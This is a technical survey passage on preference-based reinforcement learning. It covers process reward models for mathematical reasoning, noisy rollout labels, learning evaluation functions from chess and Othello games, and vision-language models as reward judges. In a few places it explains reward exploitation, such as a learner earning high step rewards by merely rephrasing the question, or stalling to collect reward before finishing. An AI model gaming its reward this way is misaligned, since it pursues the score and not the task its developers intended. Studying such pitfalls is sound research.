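The researchers trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones. No random mixture of the four constant doses could improve on the policy in both toxicity and tumour size. The policy also had a lower death rate than any of the constant doses or random doses, and the difference was statistically significant.

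The rule avoids twelve arbitrary numbers, but it still contains choices that a doctor might dispute, such as counting the worst month of toxicity instead of the average. A doctor could make the comparisons instead, but four doses form six pairs, so ten comparisons per pair would mean 60 judgements per state. With rollouts, the evaluator doesn't have to predict the future, but someone still has to build a simulation that does, and the results depend on how accurately it describes the disease.

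### Human judgements of reasoning steps

Language models that solve mathematical problems are unusually well suited to rollouts. If each line of a solution is an action, the state is the problem plus the lines written so far. A program can return to any state by giving the model that text to continue. It can also check the final answer if the correct one is available.

Before researchers used rollouts for this purpose on a large scale, they had people label the steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions and used them to train a process reward model, which scores each step. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether the final answer is right.

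Lightman and colleagues had evaluators mark each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Evaluators can check correctness mainly from the step and what came before it, but to judge progress they need some idea of what comes next. They were given the final answer, but no worked solution, to help them resolve their own misunderstandings.

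At first, evaluators judged several alternative next steps at each point, and the solution continued from one they had marked positive, or neutral if none was positive. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made what the researchers called "frustratingly slow progress", so choosing a correct step every time was not enough to reach an answer. The researchers later showed evaluators complete solutions and ended the labelling at the first negative step. This second phase supplied about 95 per cent of the labels.

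In the test, each model picked the best of many solutions to the same problem. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems, more than the outcome reward model or a majority vote among the answers. On recent science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9 per cent for the process reward model, 63.8 for the outcome reward model and 61.3 for the majority vote. The two models had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data, in which the large process reward model supplied the labels. The best scoring method treated neutral steps as positive, so it did not use the evaluators' judgements of progress.

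### Six of eight against two of eight

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human evaluators with rollouts. For each step, a language model completes the solution several times from that point, and a program checks how many completions reach the right answer.

Suppose a model has written the first two lines of a solution and is considering two possible third lines, A and B. It completes the solution eight times from each. Six completions succeed after A and two after B. There are two ways of turning these counts into labels:

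| Label | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft: share of completions that succeed | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Hard: 1 if any completion succeeds, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |

The soft labels estimate Q, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They imply the action preference A ≻ B, which is lost in the hard labels because both steps get the same score.

Eight completions is also a small sample. If A and B each had a 50 per cent chance of leading to the right answer, a gap of four or more successes would still appear about 8 per cent of the time. Fürnkranz and colleagues' method would need a statistical test before recording a preference. Training on soft labels instead uses the estimates as they are and relies on large amounts of data to average out the errors.

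More completions make the soft labels more precise but can make the hard labels less accurate. Suppose a step contains a mistake from which the model recovers 10 per cent of the time. The step receives a hard label of 1 about 34 per cent of the time with four completions and about 57 per cent of the time with eight. *Math-Shepherd* reports that its hard labels were 86 per cent accurate with four completions, and that accuracy fell as the number of completions increased.

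The preference A ≻ B can also serve directly as training data. Some methods find the step in a failed solution where the estimated chance of success falls the most. They then build a preferred and a rejected continuation of the text before that step and train on the pair with Direct Preference Optimization.

Other methods get step-level pairs from a model's judgement. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a system that answers questions by searching documents, using pairs of possible next actions, such as searching again or giving an answer. A language model labels the steps, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 84 per cent of steps in 50 trajectories they labelled by hand. A separate check against stronger models found almost perfect agreement on answers (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), moderate agreement on searches (0.52) and hardly any on intermediate reasoning (0.12). The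 check included few reasoning steps, but the pattern makes sense because the value of a reasoning step depends on what the system does with it, whereas an answer can be compared with the right one.

### Progress measured with a different policy

The chance of success after a step depends partly on how promising the solution already was. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 60 to 55 per cent, and a step in another attempt raises it from 30 to 50. A search that keeps the attempt with the higher chance of success keeps the first, although its latest step did harm. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) therefore score a step by how much it changes the chance of success, called its advantage. This doesn't affect the ranking of two steps from the same state, such as A and B, but it matters when a learner compares steps from different states.

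Setlur and colleagues also argue that the rollouts should come from a different policy than the one being trained. They call this second policy the prover. If π is the policy in training and μ is the prover, each step receives the score

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

Here Q^π is the learner's chance of success, A^μ is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the weight of that change. Using the learner as its own prover would add no information in reinforcement learning, because standard training methods already compute the learner's advantages from the outcomes.

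A good prover is neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails after almost any step and a very strong one succeeds, so nearly every step scores close to zero. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success, the learner ended up just rephrasing the question. The prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so these useless steps earned a high reward.

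One way to make a stronger prover is to let the learner try K times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a reliable check identifies the successes, the stronger prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table applies this formula to steps A and B, treating their estimated chances as exact, and to steps C and D in a harder problem.

| Prover | A | B | Gap | C | D | Gap |
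|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| Best of 4 | 99.6% | 68.4% | 31 points | 34.4% | 7.8% | 27 points |
| Best of 32 | 100% | 99.99% | 0.01 points | 96.6% | 47.6% | 49 points |

A stronger prover makes the difference between the steps harder to see on the easier problem and clearer on the harder one. Setlur and colleagues found that a best-of-4 prover guided a small model's search better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. A prover can even be weaker than the learner. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for a 9-billion-parameter model.

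Guiding the search in this way gave more than 8 per cent higher accuracy than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed five to six times fewer samples. Earlier automatic step rewards had gained only 1 to 2 per cent. Setlur and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to exploration, because a step that makes progress is rewarded even if the rest of the solution fails. But they have no automatic way to choose a prover as the learner improves, and the trained scoring model also makes errors.

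Using a separate prover also changes what "A is better than B" means. In Fürnkranz and colleagues' loop, it means that A leads to a better outcome than B if the learner then follows its current policy. With a separate prover, a different policy chooses the later steps, so the preference helps the learner only if the two policies broadly agree on which steps are good.

### Wrong steps that reach right answers

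A language model sometimes corrects its own mistake, so a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. It can also make a mistake after a correct step. If the score is supposed to measure whether a step is correct, rollouts score the wrong step too high and the correct step too low.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on step labels from three sources. In the first test, the models had to find the first error in a solution, and the score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. In the second, they had to choose the best of eight solutions, and the choice was scored by its final answer.

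| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error | Right answer, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human evaluators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best source for finding errors, despite the smaller dataset. The ranking of the sources reversed for choosing solutions, though the differences were small and a simple majority vote beat all three, at 66.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, since a model that does not penalise them does well when only the answer counts. Rollout labels also worked better than human ones for finding errors in easy school problems, scoring 74.0 against 68.2, but they scored only 19.8 against 44.3 on the hardest set.

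*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hard rollout labels agreed with human labels on only 61 to 67 per cent of steps. The seven models that generated the completions ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and labels from the largest agreed with human labels no more often than those from the smallest. This is plausible if larger models make fewer new mistakes but also recover from more of the mistakes already made.

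Xie and colleagues therefore had another language model read the successful completions and discount those that explicitly corrected the step in question. In the worked example, if both successes after B began by correcting B, its hard label would change from 1 to 0, and the preference for A would reappear. This filter raised agreement with human labels to between 67 and 71 per cent. Combined with a training method that gradually revises doubtful labels, the filter raised the average score for finding errors from 30.4 to 57.4. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler filter, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and a judging model placed the first error at the same step. This kept about 40 per cent of the data, but a model trained on that data found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

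Whether these mismatches are errors depends on what the label is for. Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness should not depend on who continues the solution. Setlur and colleagues reply, in effect, that a learner may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer, so a step's score should reflect whether it helps. Correctness seems the right standard if people will rely on the reasoning, as in a proof. The chance of success is more useful for deciding what to write next, and there human labels of correctness can mislead a learner just as short-term preferences can.

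Even then, the label measures success under only one policy. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) points out that estimates are biased if that policy differs from the optimal one, and proposes training on comparisons between steps instead of a separate label for each. Fürnkranz and colleagues addressed the problem by improving the policy and generating new rollouts each round. For a dataset the size of Xie and colleagues', which has about a million steps with eight completions each, every round would require about eight million completions.

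### Where rollouts remain useful

Cost and unreliable labels were still the two main problems in 2025, according to *SCAN* (2025), which tries to reduce both. Since then, researchers have also looked for ways to judge steps without rollouts. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and uses them to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. A formal check doesn't depend on what comes after a step, so a mistake can't pass because a model later corrects it. But the check doesn't measure whether a step makes progress, so a proof could still get stuck even if every step is valid.

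Other methods obtain step scores from outcomes without rolling out each step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives an implicit score for each step from labels on whole answers and updates its scoring model as the learner changes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for correctly predicting whether a solution's answer is right. The model learns to check individual steps because doing so helps with this prediction. *GRAIL* (2026) uses the learner's gradients, which determine how training changes the learner, to decide which parts of an answer receive more weight, without a step-scoring model.

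*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) goes further and trains a step-scoring model without human step labels or known answers. Learners can exploit mistakes in any learned score, but in the paper's experiments this was harder with this model than with one trained with labels on the same data. *VeriGate* (2026) describes rewards for final answers as reliable but sparse, and learned step scores as more detailed but open to bias and manipulation, so it tries to combine the two.

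Rollouts are harder to replace when no rule defines a correct step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that such a rule is often missing when language models act as agents, for example by using software. The value of a single action then has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. If an agent opens one file before another, nobody can mark that choice as right or wrong until the task is finished.

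But rollouts are harder in these tasks than in mathematics. Although a program can restart a test website from a saved copy as often as necessary, it cannot take back an email that an agent has sent to a real person. In a conversation, the continuation includes the user's replies, so a rollout needs a simulated user who reacts much like a real one.

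## What can be learned from comparisons between states?

A rollout has to simulate everything that follows an action. If an evaluator can judge which states are more promising, simulating one step may be enough. The learner works out which state each action leads to and takes the action that leads to the best one.

### From a ranking to a policy

Nobody can compare every pair of states in a large task, so the learner also has to score states the evaluator never saw. Wirth and colleagues describe the usual approach of fitting a utility function U to the comparisons so that U(s₁) > U(s₂) whenever the evaluator prefers s₁ to s₂. In the simplest case, U is a weighted sum of features of the state.

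Suppose a learner describes chess positions by only two features: White's lead in pawns, and whether White's king is safe (1) or exposed (0). An evaluator prefers being a pawn down with a safe king to being a pawn up with an exposed one. If a pawn has weight w₁ and safety has weight w₂, then

−w₁ + w₂ > w₁

A safe king must therefore be worth more than two pawns, and the learner can apply this to positions from any other game.

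To choose an action, the learner averages the utility of each action's possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the highest average. This requires a transition model, which the rules provide in a board game. A robot's model is usually approximate, and Wirth and colleagues warn that a planner may exploit small errors in it and produce movements that the real robot can't carry out.

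### Long-term value or immediate reward

The fitted utility U represents long-term value if the evaluator's preferences are long-term, and the learner then only needs to look one step ahead. If the preferences are short-term, U represents immediate reward and the learner has to plan.

A utility that represents long-term value can mislead the learner once the environment changes, just as long-term action preferences can. Suppose a cleaning robot with a low battery can enter room A, which has a door to the charger, or room B, which has a longer route to it. A long-term evaluator prefers A to B. A short-term evaluator considers the rooms equally good and only the charger better. If someone then locks the door between room A and the charger, a learner with the long-term utility still enters A, because the evaluator based the ranking on the old route. A learner with the short-term utility can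 replan with the new map and go through B.

Wirth and colleagues therefore describe value-type utilities as difficult to transfer, because they depend on a particular optimal policy, and reward-type utilities as easy to transfer. They add that reward-type utilities are often simpler to learn, since they don't have to reflect how the environment works. But planning with reward-type utilities requires knowing their sizes, which a ranking doesn't provide, as the choice between one visit and two showed. With value-type utilities, the right order is enough, as long as each action leads to one known state and the actions themselves don't differ in reward.

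### When the best next state is the wrong choice

According to Wirth and colleagues, long-term state preferences make the learner's task clear: it is sufficient to find the most preferred successor of each state and move there. Whether this works can be checked against the definition of an action's value:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V* of the next state)

The rule compares only the second term, so it is safe if every action in a state has the same immediate reward. Chess meets this condition because there is no reward until the game ends, and so does a race in which every step has the same penalty.

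The rule can fail when the action itself brings an immediate reward. In Task 2, R is worth more than L, but left is the better action because it gives an immediate reward of 2. In the kitchen example, the rule works when scrubbing takes fifteen minutes. In the variant where scrubbing takes four, the clean morning is still the better state, so the learner would keep washing and lose a minute each time.

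One remedy is to include past earnings in the state, so that the evaluator compares "L with 2 already earned" to "R with nothing earned". This gives the right answer, but the evaluator is then effectively comparing the two actions. A learner that knows the immediate rewards could instead add them to the utilities, but only if both are on the same scale, and utilities learned from a ranking may not be.

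Chance causes a separate problem. Suppose one action always leads to a middling state, and another is equally likely to lead to a good state or a bad one. Knowing how the three states rank doesn't tell us which action is better.

| Value of good, middling and bad state | Value of the gamble | Better action | Evaluator picks good over middling | Evaluator picks middling over bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
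| 3, 1, 0 | 1.5 | Gamble | 88% | 73% |
| 3, 2, 0 | 1.5 | Middling state | 73% | 88% |

The last two columns show the logistic model's predictions. As with actions, repeated answers reveal the gaps between the states' values if evaluators' inconsistency follows this model, and here those gaps are enough to compare the two actions. Adding the same constant to all three values raises both actions equally, so the learner doesn't need to know the constant. With a perfectly consistent evaluator, the learner would have to ask directly whether the middling state is better than the gamble, which again amounts to comparing actions. The survey's formula for the policy averages utilities, so it assumes more than a ranking.

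### Chess positions

Chess avoids both problems, since moves earn nothing by themselves and their results are certain. The opponent's reply is unknown, but chess programs assume it will be the one that leaves the program worst off. They search several moves ahead, score the positions at the end of each line, and work backwards, taking the highest score on their own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. This procedure never averages scores, so it needs only a correct ranking of positions.

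Wirth and Fürnkranz began learning such scores from annotated games in 2012, in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*. They published a larger study in 2015, which became a chapter of Wirth's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). From 86,767 annotated games, they derived 5.05 million comparisons between positions and 190,000 between moves. They compared positions only within the same game, because one annotator may call an advantage moderate where another would call it decisive. They converted each comparison between moves into a comparison between the resulting positions.

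The chess program Cuckoo scores positions with a weighted sum of features such as material (the total value of each side's pieces), king safety and threatened pieces. Wirth and Fürnkranz replaced its handmade weights with weights fitted to the comparisons, then had the versions play each other. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about five games in eight. In the first study, which used only move comparisons, the original program reached an Elo rating of 2966, a version with random weights reached 2332, and the learned versions were in between, well below the original.

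Position comparisons gave much better results, but there were about 27 times as many of them, so this doesn't establish that annotators judge positions more reliably than moves. Wirth and colleagues report that their best results, using 2.12 million comparisons and 15 features, came close to a handmade evaluation function that they consider almost optimal. The thesis instead reports 16 features and the 5.05 million comparisons above. It also reports that fitting 650 more detailed features produced a weaker player.

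Part of the remaining gap came from the annotators' choice of positions. They mostly mark interesting positions and rarely note that a player who has lost a queen for nothing is losing. A learner may instead see many games in which a player sacrifices the queen and wins. After normalisation, the learned weight for material was only 0.13 times the original. Wirth and Fürnkranz then created new examples by taking positions marked as decisive and removing another piece from the losing side. With these examples, the weight rose to 0.34 times the original and the program played better.

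The comparisons also often contradicted Cuckoo's handmade function. They matched it in 83 per cent of cases when one position was marked as decisive for White and the other as decisive for Black, but in only 61 per cent when one was marked as a slight advantage for White and the other as a slight advantage for Black. When Wirth and Fürnkranz removed every comparison that contradicted the function, the learner recovered it from as little as a tenth of the data. The thesis concludes that noise was the main obstacle. A fitting method that tolerates errors better improved play, although the program still didn't match the original.

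Some of this "noise" may arise because annotators have time to analyse what will happen next, while Cuckoo's function scores the pieces on the board. Annotators often add the moves they expect to follow, and Wirth and Fürnkranz tested whether to attach the mark to the position itself or to the position at the end of those moves. With the 16 features, attaching it to the end position gave the best results in every tournament. We would expect this if the marks are long-term judgements, and if these features describe a position more accurately once the expected exchanges are over.

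### Othello moves as comparisons

A learner can obtain comparisons between states from recorded games that nobody has annotated. In *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, Runarsson and Lucas (2014) assumed that the move a person played was better than every other legal move. For each move in 1,000 games from the French Othello league, they recorded a preference for the resulting board over each board that another legal move would have produced, which gave them more than 400,000 comparisons.

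The learner fitted a utility with 6,561 weights for patterns of discs on small groups of squares, then looked one move ahead and chose the board with the highest utility. In 1,000 other league games, it predicted 53 per cent of the moves that people played. A method that estimated the chance of winning from each board, using the same games and features, did much worse.

A test with simpler features suggests why. Corners are valuable in Othello because the opponent can never flip a disc there, and playing next to an empty corner is dangerous because it may let the opponent take it. The method that estimated the chance of winning learned the first point but not the second. By the end of a game, whoever holds the corner has often flipped the discs beside it, so the mistake can't be seen on the final board. Comparing the moves strong players chose with those they avoided reveals the mistake.

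In a tournament among the strongest programs, all of which looked one move ahead, the learner beat every opponent. It was worse at exploiting weak programs. Runarsson and Lucas suggest that it had seen few of the positions that arise from poor play, since it had trained only on games between strong players.

These comparisons are also narrower than the chess ones. Each pair contains two boards a player could reach from the same position, so the data are action preferences expressed as state preferences. They are enough for choosing a move, but they include no direct comparisons between boards from different stages of a game. The assumption behind them is sometimes false, because players choose different moves in the same position and even strong players make mistakes.

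### Costs for a walking robot

For a robot crossing rocks, every step matters, not only the final result as in a board game. *An Optimization Approach to Rough Terrain Locomotion* (Zucker, Bagnell and colleagues, 2010) describes guiding LittleDog, a small four-legged robot, over several kinds of rough ground. It starts from the problem that engineers otherwise have to design the robot's cost function carefully by hand.

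As Wirth and colleagues describe the method, the evaluator gives short-term preferences between states, and the learner fits a utility to them with the same kind of ranking method as in the chess study. A planner then treats the utility as an approximate reward and searches for a good route. The evaluator can pick any state along the planned route and add more preferences, which lets them concentrate on places where the plan looks wrong.

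These corrections partly make up for the fact that short-term preferences leave the trade-off open. Whether the planner prefers three steps on flat rock to two on loose gravel depends on the numbers the fitting method happened to assign, but an evaluator who notices a bad route can correct it indirectly. LittleDog crossed the terrain, but it also replanned its movements as it went and used reflexes and feedback control to recover from disturbances. Its success therefore shows that the approximate costs were good enough for this system, but not how accurately the preferences had determined them.

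### Vision-language models as evaluators

In recent work, the evaluator is often a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, use one to train robots from a one-sentence description of the goal:

1. The learner acts in a simulator and stores images of what happens.
2. The system draws random pairs of these images and asks the model to describe how well each achieves the goal.
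3. A second prompt asks the model to use its description to pick the better image or to report no clear difference. The system discards pairs without a clear difference.
4. A reward function for single images is fitted to the answers with the logistic model.
5. The learner trains on this reward and collects new images.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer, folding a cloth and carrying a glass of water. On all seven, it did better than asking the same model for a score from 0 to 1 or measuring how closely an image matches the text of the goal. On six tasks, it matched or exceeded a learner whose comparisons came from the simulator's true reward. It exceeded that learner at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the simulator's reward also encourages grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

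The model gave more correct answers than incorrect ones on every task, and it was generally more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. *PRIMT* (2025) reports the same pattern for visual differences between trajectories. The lower accuracy on small differences is a limitation near the end of a task, when the learner has to distinguish a nearly folded cloth from a folded one.

The model judges how close each image is to the goal. These judgments resemble long-term value, but the learner adds them up as immediate rewards. This can work if an episode has a fixed length, because a learner that opens the drawer early then collects the highest reward for the rest of the time. If the episode ends when the drawer opens, the learner may put off opening it, as it put off finishing when people praised every step. For example, if an almost open drawer scores 0.9 and an open one scores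 1, a learner with ten steps left can collect 9 by holding the drawer almost open, or 1 by opening it immediately. Subtracting 1 from every score would remove the incentive to wait, but the original and reduced scores fit the comparisons equally well. The potential-based shaping described earlier avoids the problem by rewarding changes in the score, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* applies it to scores learned from image comparisons.

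If the scores were instead treated as long-term values, a learner that always moved to the best next image could stop at the first small dip in the scores. Wang and colleagues found that the learned reward was noisy and had many such dips along successful trajectories. A learner that considers later rewards can get past them.

### What a single image cannot show

Wang and colleagues limit their method to tasks in which an image or a sequence of images shows how good a state is, and their experiments use single images. A single image may leave out part of the state. For example, a photograph of a tilted pole doesn't show whether the pole is falling or swinging back up, which determines what happens next. They also made the robot invisible in three tasks to focus the model on the object, so the image looks the same whether the arm is about to grip the drawer handle or is on the other side of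 the table.

An image of the final state also doesn't show whether the robot moved directly to the goal or took a long or unsafe detour. In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) draw the path of the robot's hand onto the last image, in a colour that darkens over time. They report that this improved the accuracy of the model's preferences by about 15 to 20 per cent on simulated manipulation tasks. The full method succeeded in around 70 to 80 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 50 per cent for standard approaches. That gain can't be credited to the drawn paths alone, because the method also takes the current policy's performance into account when fitting the reward.

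Other systems show the model more images. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the first, middle and last frame of each segment, because a single frame gave too little detail about the behaviour. *VLP* (2025) trains a preference model on whole videos. *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026) compares several ways of showing the model a robot's possible routes, including coloured trails on one image and rows of screenshots. In all three, the model compares trajectories or segments, so the learner again has to work out which part of the behaviour led to the preference.

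More frames show a model more of the past, but a long-term judgement also depends on the future. *Can VLMs Predict Future States?* (2025) tested whether models considered a real sequence of image, action and next image more likely than a manipulated one. The models generally chose the real one about half the time, about as often as they would by guessing. The test included a model with 7 billion parameters, and current models may do much better. But a model that can't predict the effect of one action has to judge an image by how finished the task looks. It may prefer a cloth folded along the wrong line to one that is still flat, even though the robot would have to unfold the misfolded cloth before starting again.

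## How does a learner work out which steps earned a trajectory preference?

An evaluator who compares complete trajectories doesn't have to predict the future, but the learner still has to work out which steps earned the preference, a problem called credit assignment. A comparison of two 50-step trajectories gives the learner at most one bit of information about 100 steps, without identifying which of them mattered. The learner can avoid this problem by judging trajectories only as wholes, or it can divide the judgement among the steps and risk dividing it wrongly.

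### Scoring whole trajectories

A learner can avoid credit assignment by treating each policy as a single option. Wirth and colleagues describe a method that does this:

1. Keep a set of candidate policies.
2. Run two of them from the same starting state and ask the evaluator which trajectory is better.
3. Repeat this until some policies clearly win more often, and discard the others.
4. Vary the winners to create new candidates, and start again.

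The learner does not need to determine why a policy won. However, the results apply only to the policies compared, so each new set of candidates needs new comparisons.

Other methods reuse the evaluator's answers by fitting a score for whole trajectories. One sorts similar states into groups, describes each trajectory by the share of time it spends in each group, and learns a weight for every group. It can then score new trajectories without asking the evaluator. Another taught a robot arm to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. It learned a score for the settings that controlled the movement, and the robot's performance levelled off after about 80 policy updates. Wirth and colleagues think this approach is probably unsuitable for policies with many settings.

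Counting wins can also favour the wrong policy when chance affects the outcome. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, give the example of a policy that earns 1 in one run out of ten and nothing otherwise. Its average return is ten times that of a policy that always earns 0.01, but a perfectly accurate evaluator prefers the other policy's trajectory nine times out of ten. They also prove that such an evaluator's preferences can go round in a circle, as in this example:

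| Policy | Return | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | Always 2 | 2.0 |
| Y | 4 with probability 0.4, otherwise 1 | 2.2 |
| Z | 3 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 1.8 |

X beats Y in 60 per cent of comparisons, Y beats Z in 64 per cent, and Z beats X in 60 per cent. Y has the highest average return, but the win counts don't show this.

### Splitting the score into steps

Christiano and colleagues' learner, like many later ones, fits a reward to each step so that the sums over trajectories explain the evaluator's choices under the logistic model. This requires no explicit decision about which step was responsible, because the same step appears in many trajectories alongside different steps.

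Suppose a robot packs a parcel, drives it across a warehouse and hands it over. It can do each step carefully (C) or hastily (H). Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the extra reward for taking care over packing, driving and handing over. An evaluator compares CCC with HHC many times and prefers CCC in 88 per cent of cases. Under the logistic model, *a* + *b* = 2. The answers provide no information about *c*, because the robot hands the parcel over carefully in both trajectories.

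The table shows four ways of dividing the credit, and what each one predicts for a new comparison.

| Explanation | *a* | *b* | CCC preferred to HHC | CHC preferred to HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only packing matters | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Only driving matters | 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Both matter equally | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Careful packing makes up for slow driving | 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |

Comparing CHC with HCC can separate these explanations, because the answers depend on *a* − *b*, but repeating the original question can't. Once the learner knows both the sum and the difference, it can calculate *a* and *b*. To find *c*, it also needs a comparison such as CCC with CCH.

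The ambiguity doesn't always cause harm. If the robot copies CCC, it loses nothing under the first three explanations in the table and loses 1 under the last. But if it has time to take care over only one step, it needs to know whether to choose packing or driving.

### Spreading a preference over shared states

Wirth and Fürnkranz took a different approach in 2013, in work that includes *EPMC* (2013). They turned each trajectory preference into several weaker action preferences, as Wirth explains in his thesis:

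1. The learner runs its policy and records the trajectory.
2. It runs the policy again from the same start. When it reaches a state that the earlier trajectory also visited, it tries a different action. Elsewhere it follows the best policy it has found so far.
3. The evaluator picks the better trajectory.
4. In each shared state, the learner records some evidence that the winning trajectory's action was better.

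Following the best known policy outside the shared states makes it more plausible that those states explain the result. The learner still has to decide how much evidence each shared state provides. Wirth and Fürnkranz start by assuming a 50 per cent chance that the preferred trajectory took the better action in any one of them. They also assume that a trajectory's chance of being preferred equals the share of these states in which it took the better action.

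With two shared states, a trajectory has the better action in neither with probability 1/4, in one with probability 1/2, and in both with probability 1/4. Multiplying these by the chances of winning (0, 1/2 and 1) gives 0, 1/4 and 1/4. If the trajectory did win, it is therefore equally likely to have had one better action or two. The probability that its action was better in a particular shared state is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1, or 75 per cent. For K shared states, the same calculation gives

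(K + 1) / (2K)

This is 60 per cent for five states and 52.5 per cent for twenty. The longer two trajectories overlap, the less a learner can infer about any one action from a single preference.

A second version adds the assumption that every step contributes about equally to the return. Suppose one attempt at balancing a pole lasts 200 steps and another lasts 100, and both pass through the same state after 50 steps. At that point, 75 per cent of the return is still to come in the longer attempt and 50 per cent in the shorter one. Without discounting, the ratio between the remaining returns is 1.5 times the ratio between the total returns. The learner can't work out the ratio between the totals from a preference alone, so it deliberately underestimates that ratio by setting it to 1.

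Wirth tested both versions on three control tasks, using preferences from a program that always preferred the higher return. The version that assumed equal steps learned reliably from one comparison per round on all three tasks. The other version needed one comparison per round on mountain car, 15 on pole-balancing and 45 on a task with a two-part pendulum. Fürnkranz and colleagues' earlier rollout method would have needed at least 300 per round.

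The learner improved only slightly when Wirth also told it exactly how much better the winning trajectory was. A conventional algorithm that received a numerical reward at every step did clearly better at balancing the pole. In these tasks, knowing which steps were good seems to have mattered more than knowing how strongly the evaluator preferred one trajectory.

The tasks suited the equal-steps assumption because each step had the same reward or penalty. Wirth also tried a small grid world with random step penalties that averaged 10. When the penalties had a standard deviation of 1, the resulting policy was 4.3 per cent worse than one learned from numerical rewards, and at 3.33 it was 16.4 per cent worse. The loss could be much larger in a task where one mistake, such as dropping the parcel, decides the outcome.

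### When the value of a step depends on other steps

Adding up step rewards works only if each reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a carefully packed parcel survives fast driving, but a hastily packed one breaks unless the robot drives carefully. An evaluator prefers CHC to CCC, because careful driving wastes time when the parcel is already safe, and HCC to HHC, because careful driving saves a hastily packed parcel. The first preference requires *b* to be negative and the second requires it to be positive, so no choice of *a*, *b* and *c* fits both.

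The sum works again if the state includes how well the robot packed the parcel, because careful driving can then have a different reward in each case. Wirth and colleagues warn that the assumption easily fails when the evaluator has more information about the state than the policy does. Here, the evaluator may have watched the packing on video while the robot's state contains only its position.

Order can cause the same difficulty. Suppose one clip shows a walking robot stumble and then take a good stride, and another shows the stride first. If the reward is −1 for the stumble and +1 for the stride, both clips add up to 0, and the model predicts that each will be preferred half the time. But an evaluator may give more weight to the ending. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a benchmark that simulates such evaluators by reducing the weight of earlier rewards. If each step back in time halves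 the weight, the clip that ends with the stride scores 0.5 and the other −0.5. The simulated evaluator then prefers the clip that ends with the stride 73 per cent of the time, and a learner that uses plain sums has to treat that preference as noise.

Some newer models account for history and order. Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer (2023) is a neural network that bases each step's reward on that step and those before it, and learns how heavily each step should count. It could therefore reward careful driving only after hasty packing, or give more weight to the end of a clip. Gao and colleagues' Hindsight Preference Learning (2024) scores a step in light of what happened afterwards, then averages over likely continuations so that a lucky outcome doesn't earn the step full credit. However, more flexible models generally need more comparisons, because more explanations can fit the same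 data. A policy that receives only the current state as input may also be unable to act on a reward that depends on the past.

Abdelkareem and colleagues also report a guarantee for learners that don't divide the score into steps. These learners score the whole trajectory as a weighted sum of its features, such as length or smoothness. If the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, its average loss per round falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it about tenfold. But someone has to choose the features in advance, and the loss grows with the number of features.

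Other ways of combining steps can make learning extremely slow. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, like opening a combination lock. They prove that a learner given only recorded attempts, each labeled a success or failure, may need on the order of 2ᴴ attempts for a task of H steps. For 20 steps with two options each, that is about a million attempts. Comparing pairs of attempts would hardly help, because two failures look equally bad.

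A mathematical proof resembles this lock because one wrong step invalidates it. But the result describes a worst case in which almost every recorded attempt fails, while a language model that already solves a third of its problems produces plenty of successes to learn from.

### Trajectories that start in different places

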